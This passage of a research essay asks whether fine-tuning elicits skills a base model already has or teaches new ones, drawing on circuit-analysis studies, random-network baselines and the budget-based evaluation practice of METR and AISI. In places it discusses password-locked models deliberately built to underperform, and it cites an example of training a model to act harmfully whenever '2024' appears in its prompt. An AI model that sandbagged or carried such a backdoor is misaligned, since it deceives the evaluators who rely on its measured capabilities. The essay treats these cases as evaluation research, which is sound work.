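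With task complexity, an evaluator can exclude even short tables by looking at *I*(*T<sub>δ</sub>*; *θ*) rather than at the number of bits supplied. A random table of ten rows takes about 100 bits to write down whether or not the program can use the model, so the model contains no information about the table. The same is true of a random table of any length. We also know roughly what *C*(*T<sub>δ</sub>*) is for a random table, because there are too few short programs to produce more than a tiny fraction of the possible tables.

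This solution fails for a new fact expressed in ordinary language, such as the invented country's change of capital. A program that answers questions about the move would have to encode much of the English language if it had no model to draw on, but with a model it needs only one additional sentence. The model contains nearly all the information the task requires, but lacks the one fact that every answer depends on. Telling the model the new capital might take 20 bits, fewer than the password for the locked model. The number of bits doesn't reflect that the sentence supplies something missing from the weights, while the password selects a skill they already contain.

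School mathematics raises the same question. The 1,400 bits that took Olmo3-32B to 72.2 per cent, like the 13 coefficients described earlier, are too few to contain much mathematics. But a program of about 1.2 million bits raised the score only to 78.4 per cent, so some of the remaining skill may require much more information. The 1,400 bits could encode several worked solutions, because the model compresses text it finds predictable. It is unclear whether such solutions would have selected a method the model already had or shown it for the first time how to combine familiar steps.

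## Whether fine-tuning reuses mechanisms already present

Selecting a method that a base model already has could take as many bits as teaching it to combine familiar steps, but the two should look different inside the network. An evaluator could therefore compare the model's circuits, which are sets of components that together compute something, before and after fine-tuning. Under this cutoff, fine-tuning is elicitation if the trained model does the task with a circuit it already had, and teaching if fine-tuning built the circuit.

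The question of whether fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms fits Kenny's distinction between an ability and its vehicle, the part or structure that gives something the ability. A car's brakes, for example, are the vehicle of its ability to slow down. For a model's ability, the obvious candidate is a circuit. The number of training examples, the amount of compute and the number of weights changed are at best indirect evidence of whether the vehicle existed before fine-tuning.

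### How researchers find a circuit

Much of this work concerns attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one token's position to another's. In pruning, researchers delete weights or units and see which deletions affect performance on the task. Probes, like those trained on ELMo, test whether the network's internal vectors contain some piece of information.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, so researchers also use activation patching. They run the network on two prompts, copy one component's output from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer changes. Suppose the first prompt mentions a pear and the second is identical except that it mentions an apple. If copying a single attention head's output changes the second answer from "apple" to "pear", that head carries the name of the fruit. Path patching changes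 only what one component passes to another, which shows whether that connection affects the answer.

### Old skills under a wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues define a capability in terms of these internal vectors. Let *f* be a function, such as counting the letter *a*, and let each input *x* contain an instruction to use *f* and some data *x<sub>d</sub>*. A model *M* has the capability if, for every such input, some layer *l* satisfies

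Read<sub>*l*</sub>(*M*(*x*)) = *f*(*x<sub>d</sub>*)

Read<sub>*l*</sub> is a linear layer trained on pre-training data to read the value from the vectors at layer *l*. A model can have the capability even if its final answer is wrong, as long as the right value is present at some layer. The definition also limits each capability to a range of inputs, so an 8-bit adder counts as able to add even though it fails on larger numbers.

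Some of the experiments used Tracr, a library that turns a short program into transformer weights, so the researchers knew exactly what the model could do. In others, a small transformer learned several tasks on strings generated by random grammar rules, including counting how often a given letter appeared. In one version, 99.9 per cent of the counting examples in pre-training concerned *a* and only 0.1 per cent concerned *b*. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count *b* in strings that contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. A model can get all of these right by counting *a* and adding one.

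The fine-tuned model seems to have counted *a* and added one, since it counted *b* well only in strings with one more *b* than *a*. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count *a* and lowered its score on *b*. A probe could still read the number of *a*s from its internal vectors. Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper, a small transformation *g* that turns an existing capability *f* into *g*(*f*(*x*)). Here *f* counts *a* and *g* adds one.

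This is clear evidence that fine-tuning can reuse an old mechanism, but the model still could not count *b*. When *b* had been more common in pre-training, the fine-tuned model could count it in strings without the pattern. Even then, its accuracy started low, and Jain and colleagues infer that it learned to count *b* during fine-tuning. The existing mechanism therefore made the skill easier to teach, but the training was not pure elicitation.

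They also retrained the fine-tuned models to count *a* again. Models that had often seen *b* in pre-training recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had rarely seen it took about 3,000. A comparison model, pre-trained to count *b* instead of *a*, needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

The results were similar for small language models trained on TinyStories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models to stop writing stories with twists, then trained them to write twists again. Before this retraining, one of these models and a control that had seen no twists in pre-training each wrote twists in 12 per cent of their stories. After 30 steps the figures were 56 per cent for the fine-tuned model and 31 per cent for the control, and after 300 steps they were 69 and 44 per cent. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps. The fine-tuned model's early lead suggests that the first round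 of fine-tuning had suppressed the skill rather than removed it.

Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters underlying capabilities, but they studied only fine-tuning with low learning rates. The evidence for wrappers was strongest when the learning rate was a hundredth of the pre-training rate. At a tenth of the pre-training rate, probes detected less of the old skill in models that had rarely seen *b*. Longer training or higher learning rates might change capabilities much more.

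### The same heads, and more of them

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced a circuit that Llama-7B, a full-sized language model, uses to keep track of objects in seven boxes. Given a prompt such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q … Box F contains the", the model should continue with "apple".

They used path patching to find 90 attention heads that mattered for this task, then dropped those that contributed very little. The remaining 72 fall into four groups. One group seems to collect information about the phrase that describes each box. Another detects the position of the correct object, a third passes that position to the end of the prompt, and the last uses it to fetch the object's name.

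They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. To see what these heads could do alone, they replaced the output of each remaining head with its average. The feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately, stayed in place.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% |
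| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with a low-rank adapter | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without an adapter | 82% | 72% |

Random sets with the same number of heads scored almost zero, so the circuit survived fine-tuning. The heads also kept their roles. When Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of the fetching heads from the arithmetic-trained models into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to the level of those models. The rest of the base model could therefore already use the improved signal.

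However, some of the improvement depended on heads outside the original circuit. When the researchers searched the two arithmetic-trained models again, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly included the original 72. Goat-7B gained 16 percentage points over Llama-7B. By a rough estimate, 7 of those points came from better performance by the original heads, and the other 9 required additional heads. An evaluator who uses this cutoff has to decide whether a circuit that grows from 72 heads to 175 is still the same circuit.

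The conclusion that fine-tuning enhances an existing mechanism is reasonable here, because the base model already solved two thirds of the problems and the arithmetic training data had nothing to do with boxes. We can infer much less from this result about tasks that a base model almost always fails.

### A familiar signal with a new effect

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, often backtrack, meaning they abandon one approach, write something like "Wait", and try another. Venhoff and colleagues had shown that researchers can control this behaviour by adding a suitable vector to a model's internal state. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked where that vector comes from.

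The researchers used a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and had GPT-4o mark where this model backtracked in 300 of its solutions. They took the model's average internal vector just before those points and subtracted its average vector over the solutions in general. Adding this difference at the tenth layer made the model backtrack more.

They then fed the same solutions to the base model, which had received no reasoning training, and calculated a second vector from its internal state. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 would mean exactly the same direction). The base model's vector made the reasoning model backtrack about as well as the reasoning model's own vector did, but neither vector made the base model backtrack.

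The base model therefore already had a relevant representation but did not use it to decide when to start again. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed this representation rather than building the whole mechanism from scratch. The same evidence implies that fine-tuning added or strengthened whatever connects the representation to the behaviour. Whether this counts as elicitation depends on whether the capability is the representation or the complete mechanism.

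They studied only one reasoning model and found only part of the mechanism. The direction was often present when the model didn't backtrack, and sometimes absent when it did.

More recent work emphasises how fine-tuning changes a model. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) describes a model's internal activity during reasoning as a series of switches between discrete states. In models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, reasoning training produced more distinct patterns of switching, and the paper concludes that it reorganises the model's internal dynamics globally. Yet transplanting these dynamics into base models improved their performance on hard problems, which is hard to explain unless the base models already had much of the mechanism that the dynamics control.

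### New connections between old components

Prakash and colleagues chose a task that the base model already did fairly well. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose arithmetic tasks on which the model initially scored low. Fine-tuning all the weights raised accuracy from 18.3 to 79.2 per cent on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and from 15.7 to 91.5 per cent on number sequences.

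They used a faster approximation to patching that estimates the importance of every connection between components, and kept the top 5 per cent as the circuit. As fine-tuning progressed, the connections in the circuit changed two to three times as much as the components did. Most of the changes were in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed.

Part of this difference comes from how evaluators count the parts of a circuit. In a circuit of five heads with ten connections each, fine-tuning could replace half of each head's connections while keeping all five heads. An evaluator who lists heads would correctly report complete reuse, while one who lists connections would correctly report a major change.

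However, the changed connections do seem to matter. When Wang and colleagues gave larger adapters to the five layers where connections changed most, accuracy on number sequences reached 92.2 per cent, compared with 81.7 per cent when five random layers got the larger adapters.

They also tested two-step problems, such as (61 − 45) × 45. The pre-trained model got only 0.9 per cent of these right, and fine-tuning with an adapter raised this to as much as 67.2 per cent. The researchers merged the circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division, then compared the result with the circuit for two-step problems. Of the 100 most important connections in each, 69 were the same. The two single-step circuits had 51 of their top 100 in common, so much of the overlap may come from connections that any arithmetic task uses. The remaining overlap suggests that the two-step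 circuit draws on the single-step ones, but the pre-trained model's 0.9 per cent score shows that it could not yet combine the steps reliably.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), who proposed the limit of 650 examples, make a stronger claim in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, that fine-tuning creates circuits for particular tasks. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to choose the better of two answers to logic puzzles. In one puzzle, the clues partly describe the order of seven materials by density ("F is denser than G", "C is the third most dense"), and the question is which material is second. The model reached 99 per cent accuracy on new puzzles of this kind, where guessing would give 50. Clymer and colleagues found this suspiciously good, and suggest that the puzzles are simple enough for fine-tuning to have built a circuit specially for them.

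They did not look for that circuit, so their only evidence for it is the high score. The model might have used an existing ability to compare and sort, or a regularity in the wrong answers. Training used 3,200 examples, counting repetitions (100 steps of 32), whereas the mostly random transformer described earlier needed ten million to learn addition. If LLaMA did acquire a new circuit, fine-tuning probably built it largely from parts that pre-training had supplied.

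### Circuits in random networks

The trivialization objection can also apply here. If a circuit counts as present whenever deleting the right weights would reveal it, a sufficiently large random network contains circuits for almost everything. The forum post *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* examines this possibility. One commenter cites *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, in which researchers reached 65 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They only chose which weights to delete and left the rest at their random values.

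Pruning a random network can produce a particular circuit because there are so many combinations of connections to keep. Suppose the circuit needs a connection with weight 0.371, and the random network has 20 parallel connections with random weights between −1 and 1. (In an ordinary network, the parallel routes can run through extra units.) There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to choose which connections to keep, and at least one will almost certainly give a total weight within 0.001 of the target. Each further connection doubles the number of choices, so the random network does not have to be astronomically larger than the circuit.

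It would be a mistake to credit the random network with the result, because choosing the subset supplies at least as much information as writing in the correct weight. Choosing among a million subsets takes about 20 bits, whereas specifying a weight between −1 and 1 to within 0.001 takes only about 10. *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* similarly argues that pruning does much of the training. It gives the example of a network in which several connections join every pair of units, each with half the weight of the one before. Deleting some of these connections can produce any circuit with that number of units, but it seems wrong to say that the original network contained anything useful.

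The definition that Jain and colleagues use has a similar weakness if an evaluator may train the linear readout on any data. Suppose we feed the 1,000 names in the arbitrary table to a random network that has a layer with at least 1,000 units. That layer's output vectors will normally be linearly independent, so a linear readout can map them exactly to any 1,000 numbers. The random network would then count as already having the capability to recite the table. Jain and colleagues avoid this by training the readout only on pre-training data, which can't contain the table. But a random network has no pre-training data, so their definition gives no result for it.

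Methods that search for meaningful features need a similar check. A sparse autoencoder, one popular tool, is a small network trained to express each internal vector as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a recognisable concept. To test this automatically, they have a language model read passages that activate a direction, describe what the passages have in common, and then use that description to judge which marked words activate the direction.

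Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared trained models with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings the scores were similar. The gap narrowed as the models grew, which is a concern for using the scores on very large models. In a control where every occurrence of a word received a fresh random input vector, the scores fell almost to chance.

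A likely explanation is that random layers preserve structure already present in language. If the word "dog" always enters the network as the same vector, some direction in a later layer will respond to "dog", even if the network has learned nothing about dogs. Consistent with this, Heap and colleagues found that directions in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained models than in random ones, where they stayed tied to one or a few words, although the average scores did not reflect this difference.

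Some of the evidence for reuse survives these results. Ward and colleagues took a vector from one network and used it successfully in another, which would be very unlikely to work if the first had random weights. Wang and colleagues also checked their method on a random transformer. Keeping the top 5 per cent of connections yields a "circuit" for any network, even one that can't do the task, but when they altered the problems, the random network's circuit changed much more than the pre-trained model's, which kept roughly the same connections.

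### Requiring the circuit to be active

A natural reply is that a circuit counts as already present only if it is active before fine-tuning. *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* makes this point about recognising dogs. Pruning may reveal a dog detector in a random network, but before pruning, the detector's units do not respond to dogs because the rest of the network interferes with them. The same reply applies to the random transformer with trained embeddings. Its frozen layers could do something useful with the right inputs, but the embeddings did not supply them before training.

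It is hard to say what counts as active. Requiring a single unit that responds to dogs seems too strict, since several units could carry the information jointly. One commenter suggests allowing any weighted combination of units, and the post's author would also include the effect of every weight on the output. In the lazy training described earlier, a wide network learns by combining exactly these effects, which its random weights fix in advance. The commenter asks whether, in that case, any network that can learn to recognise dogs already has a dog detector. The author replies that this is nearly right, so a loose enough definition of "active" brings back the trivial conclusion.

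A better requirement is that some component carries the relevant information on ordinary inputs, and that changing this component changes what the model does. The entity-tracking circuit meets this requirement, because patching its heads altered the base model's answers. The backtracking vector meets only part of it, because the base model represents the signal but doesn't respond by backtracking.

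To meet this requirement, the circuit shouldn't need to already produce correct answers to the prompt in question, since that would exclude every latent capability. For example, a base model that continues a worksheet might use its arithmetic circuit only when the prompt includes worked examples. The circuit should therefore count if the model uses it on some suitable prompt. The evaluator then has to exclude prompts that supply the answer, as with any definition of capability that relies on prompting.

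### What the evidence can settle

The locked model should meet this requirement easily. Its programming circuit is active whenever the prompt contains the password, so an evaluator could identify the components it uses with the password and check whether the unlocked model uses the same ones without it. The wrapper experiments make it likely that the components are the same, but those experiments involved much smaller models and simpler skills. A random network fails the requirement for any complex skill, as long as the evaluator doesn't train an elaborate readout or choose which weights to delete.

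The arbitrary table is harder to exclude. Pre-trained models can recall facts about named people and places, so they must already have a mechanism for this. Fine-tuning might store the 1,000 new numbers by adjusting that mechanism slightly, without adding any component or connection. The training would then count as elicitation under the cutoff, even though every number was new. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to check whether the mechanism's contents, as well as its structure, were there before fine-tuning, which again requires measuring the information that training supplied.

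The evidence also comes from fairly small models. Researchers traced the entity-tracking circuit in a model with 7 billion parameters, the arithmetic circuits in models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion, and the backtracking vector in one with 8 billion. The study of switching between states included models of up to 32 billion, but it describes broad patterns of activity rather than individual circuits. Even GPT-3 was several times larger than the largest of these models. The tasks traced in most detail also have very short answers, such as the name of an object or the result of a sum. Solving a competition problem can take thousands of tokens, and a map of the circuits involved would be far more complicated.

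For school mathematics, the findings suggest that fine-tuning reuses many of the base model's components and changes how they work together. Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis can cite the reused components, but critics can reply that the connections between them are new. More detailed circuit maps would show exactly what changed, but the two sides would still have to agree on how much of the mechanism a base model needs before it counts as able to do the mathematics.

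## Reporting capability relative to a budget

None of the cutoffs alone sorts every clear case correctly, and most need a number that nobody knows how to choose. An evaluator could stop looking for a single cutoff, most simply by saying that the boundary between elicitation and teaching is vague but good enough.

### Elicitation as a vague term

Nobody can name the exact height at which a person becomes tall, but a two-metre basketball player is tall and a toddler is not. "Elicitation" may work in the same way. No single additional example turns elicitation into teaching, yet unlocking a locked model with one demonstration is elicitation, and fully pre-training a randomly initialised network is teaching. This is a good answer to the objection that a distinction needs an exact boundary.

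It doesn't justify the cutoffs, however. Height puts people in the right order, and only the point where "tall" begins is unclear. The scales for fine-tuning often put clear cases in the wrong order. Teaching a model a made-up table of ten rows takes fewer examples than unlocking the locked model's performance on MMLU, though the first is clearly teaching and the second is clearly elicitation. Vagueness about where elicitation ends doesn't explain this error, so the fault is in the scales.

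METR's guidelines show how evaluators can work with rough categories. METR places "tradeoffs" between spurious and real failures. These are failures with an easy fix for one kind of task, but the fix may cause trouble on another. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. The evaluator may correct such failures during the test, or try to fix them on the development tasks and count any that remain as real.

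METR also sorts gaps in knowledge by how widely a fix applies. A model that doesn't know today's date lacks information, but METR calls the failure spurious because one line added to every prompt removes it. METR counts it as a real failure when a model doesn't know a fact that matters only to a particular task. This rule is practical, but it does not separate what the model already knew from what the evaluator supplied.

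### The score as a function of the budget

An evaluator can instead report how the score changes with the amount of help. Let

*S<sub>M</sub>*(*n*, *C*, *b*)

be the best score that model *M* can reach if the elicitor uses at most *n* training examples, *C* operations of compute and *b* bits of information. A cutoff fixes these three numbers and asks whether the score is high enough. A budget-relative report gives the scores for a range of budgets, and readers can apply whatever limit suits them.

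Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, used curves of this kind to compare representations, the forms in which data reach a learning program. They warn that comparing representations at only one dataset size can mislead. Their example is the task of predicting the parity of a hidden subset of bits. One representation is the correct answer with occasional random errors, and the other is the raw bits. If there are 30 bits and the error rate is 10 per cent, then with five examples the error-prone answer gives 90 per cent accuracy and the raw bits give little better than guessing. With 40 examples, ordinary algebra will almost certainly identify the subset, so the raw bits give perfect accuracy while the error-prone answer stays at 90 per cent.

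Whitney and colleagues also criticise mutual information, a measure that considers only the best possible result with unlimited data. By this measure, no representation is ever better than the raw data, and an intercepted coded message is highly informative about the enemy's plan, however much computation it would take to break the code. The trivialization objection also relies on the unlimited-data end of the curve, where differences in how easily something can be learned no longer count.

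### Two models whose curves cross

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes models A and B on the same task, with the same method, and gets these scores:

| Training examples | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 20% |
| 100 | 63% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 80% |

Each tenfold increase in examples adds 3 points to A's score and 20 to B's. After *k* such increases from the starting point of ten examples, the scores are equal when

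60 + 3*k* = 20 + 20*k*,

which gives *k* ≈ 2.35, or about 2,250 examples. A is ahead below that number and B is ahead above it. The question "Which is more capable?" therefore has no answer until someone specifies a budget.

Whitney and colleagues prefer to fix the standard of success and measure the resources needed to reach it, but the ranking can depend on the standard too. To score 60 per cent, A needs 10 examples and B needs 1,000. To score 75 per cent, B needs about 5,600, while A would need a million if its curve continued at the same rate. Averaging scores across budgets doesn't settle the ranking either, because the result depends on which budgets are included. A has the higher average over all four (64.5 against 50 per cent), but B has the higher average over the two largest (70 against 67.5).

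An evaluator who refuses to fine-tune has also chosen a budget of zero. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models' rankings on two mathematics tests agreed much more closely after each model was trained on the kind of task in each test. Without such training, scores may partly reflect which models are already familiar with a test.

Real curves can also cross. In Hernandez and colleagues' experiments, pre-training helped with Python when data was scarce, but the smallest networks did better when trained from random weights if data was plentiful. If one model is ahead at every budget, we can call it more capable at the task without naming a budget.

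### How evaluators state their budgets

METR describes its budget mainly in terms of effort. It designed its example protocol for a small team with a few million dollars (METR, 2024), a small sum compared with the cost of training a leading model. Its guidelines require at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. Evaluators must also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and METR suggests that another team later try to do so.

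The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recommends in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study and report both positive and negative results. The techniques the protocol describes, such as better prompts, tools and choosing among several answers, all leave the model's weights unchanged.

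AISI's most detailed work on budgets, *More compute, more capability*, concerns the tokens a model uses while attempting a task. It argues that a model's capability is a curve over this compute, and that if the curve is still rising when the test stops, the last score is only a lower bound on capability. AISI estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. For the best models, this length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Progress between models released over the past year also looked about 60 per cent faster at the larger budget.

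A larger budget need not make each attempt expensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, although the total grows with the number of tasks and repeats. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only after the limit rose above 10 million tokens. AISI asks evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, so that readers can tell a weak model from a test that stopped too early.

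*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit of more tokens varies greatly between tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models and the sample had only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

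McFadyen and colleagues also show that a token limit only partly describes a budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when a program told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. Each such message gives the model up to one bit of information. When the researchers divided the same total number of tokens among ten separate attempts and counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, the average score on this test rose from 41.7 to 60.6 per cent. They recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range, and justifying a test's rules by its purpose.

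The same approach could work for fine-tuning, but measuring the curves would take more work. One long attempt at a task covers every smaller token budget, because the evaluator can record when the solution appeared. Testing 10, 100 and 1,000 training examples normally takes three separate training runs. The evaluator also has to report compute and information, not just the number of examples, since Wang and colleagues' training on one example involved more than a million sampled answers.

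### Letting the purpose set the limit

An evaluator who needs a single number can choose the budget to fit the decision. AISI points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, expert knowledge and access to computing. If the concern is a small criminal group, the evaluator can set the budget at what such a group could plausibly obtain. In the example, model A might pose the greater risk if malicious users have 10 training examples, and model B if they have 10,000.

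Whether the distinction between elicitation and teaching still matters depends on what the evaluator wants to rule out. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes two aims. One is human-bounding elicitation, in which a test team stands in for people who might modify or misuse the model. If the team is at least as capable as those people, its result is a reasonable upper bound on what they could get the model to do. For example, 100 full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the likely lone-wolf terrorists. No team can stand in for everyone who might work on a published model over the years, but if the model stays on secure servers, the developer can repeat the test as methods improve.

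As with Anthropic's security policy, it doesn't matter here whether fine-tuning elicits a skill or teaches it, so the budget-relative score is what the evaluator needs.

Generalization-bounding elicitation aims to put an upper bound on the dangerous behaviour that inputs in deployment might bring out of a model, including behaviour that did not appear in testing. Nobody fine-tunes the model at that stage, so teaching it a skill during the test would make the bound too high to be informative. Redwood Research gives the example of training a model to behave harmfully whenever "2024" appears in its prompt, which even GPT-2 could probably learn. Developers can reduce this problem by training on tasks unlike the test tasks, but the training may then fail to bring out a skill the model has. For this purpose, the evaluator still has to separate elicitation from teaching, which choosing a budget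 doesn't do.

### What one training procedure can bound

Redwood Research defines a capability as an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. A score after fine-tuning may fall below that bound. If model A reaches 60 per cent after training on ten examples, a better procedure might reach 75 per cent with the same ten. To use 60 per cent as an upper bound, the evaluator has to argue that nothing in the deployment would make the model score higher.

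That argument can fail for ordinary reasons. Human demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few of them. They may also show the model a worse method than it would use on its own. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as the human participants, so a model trained to imitate people might lose a strategy that suits it. Human judges may not recognise the best answers, and reinforcement learning may never find the best strategy if there are too many to search. Redwood Research also suggests that future models might learn over weeks within a single task, an ability that ordinary training could struggle to bring out.

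Locked models provide a partial check, since the evaluator knows the score with the password and can see whether training recovers it. For example, an evaluator who had trained Greenblatt and colleagues' model only on the reference explanations of mistakes in code would have underestimated it. But Redwood Research notes that this check can confirm recovery only up to a level that someone can already observe, and that researchers designed all these models to underperform.

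Every measured curve is therefore a lower estimate of *S<sub>M</sub>*. In the example, the two models are only six points apart at 1,000 examples, so a better procedure for B could move the crossing point well below 2,250. A report should name the training procedure as well as the size of the budget.

### Accepting the conclusion in a weak sense

Someone could also accept that a random network has every capability a network of its size can learn, but add that this sense of "capability" is too weak to be useful. Lewis's account of "can" allows this sense if we hold only the architecture fixed. On the curve, the claim is about the score with an unlimited budget, and it is probably true for most tasks of interest.

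The claim is harmless as long as nobody uses the weak sense of "capable" to make decisions. In that sense, a rule against releasing any model "capable" of designing a weapon would prohibit releasing a large model with random weights. Anyone who accepts the claim therefore needs a stronger sense for practical use, and has to specify its budget or other condition.

### Whether a budget changes the subject

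A critic may object that people want to know what capabilities a model already has, while the curve shows the resources needed to produce a result. Anna needed a reminder and Carl needs years of lessons, but on this view the time is only a sign of what ability each of them already has.

One reply is that the amount of fine-tuning a model needs is a fact about the model. We measure how fragile a glass is by how hard a blow it takes to break it, and the result describes the glass even though someone else delivers the blow. Likewise, if an evaluator applies the same fine-tuning to two networks of the same design and one learns much faster, the difference must come from their starting weights or from chance in the training.

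This reply works for many purposes, including estimating what an attacker could do, but it doesn't fully answer the critic. A model can learn ten random numbers from very little training even if it knew none of them beforehand, so we still need to know what the training supplied. A budget-relative report gives the critic evidence about what the model already had, but it doesn't always settle the question. On school mathematics, it also lets people who disagree about the word "capable" accept the same measurements. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this approach, reporting program lengths and declining to set a threshold.

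### The random network and the locked model

A budget-relative report still clearly separates the locked model from the random network on any substantial skill. On programming, one demonstration often restores most of the locked model's hidden performance, while a random network of the same design would still produce gibberish after thousands of demonstrations and would begin to improve only after training on vastly more text. With enough data their scores might meet, so a report has to include small budgets to show the difference.

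On trivial tasks, such as giving the same answer to every question, the curves may be close together from the start, and a report that shows them close together is accurate.

The shape of the curve also helps distinguish the arbitrary table from the locked model. A model that has seen 100 of the table's 1,000 rows can recite about 10 per cent of the table, and one that has seen 500 can recite about half, so the score rises in proportion to the number of rows the elicitor supplies. The locked model's score jumps after one demonstration. But a new fact, such as the invented country's change of capital, could produce a similar jump, so readers also need to see the training examples.
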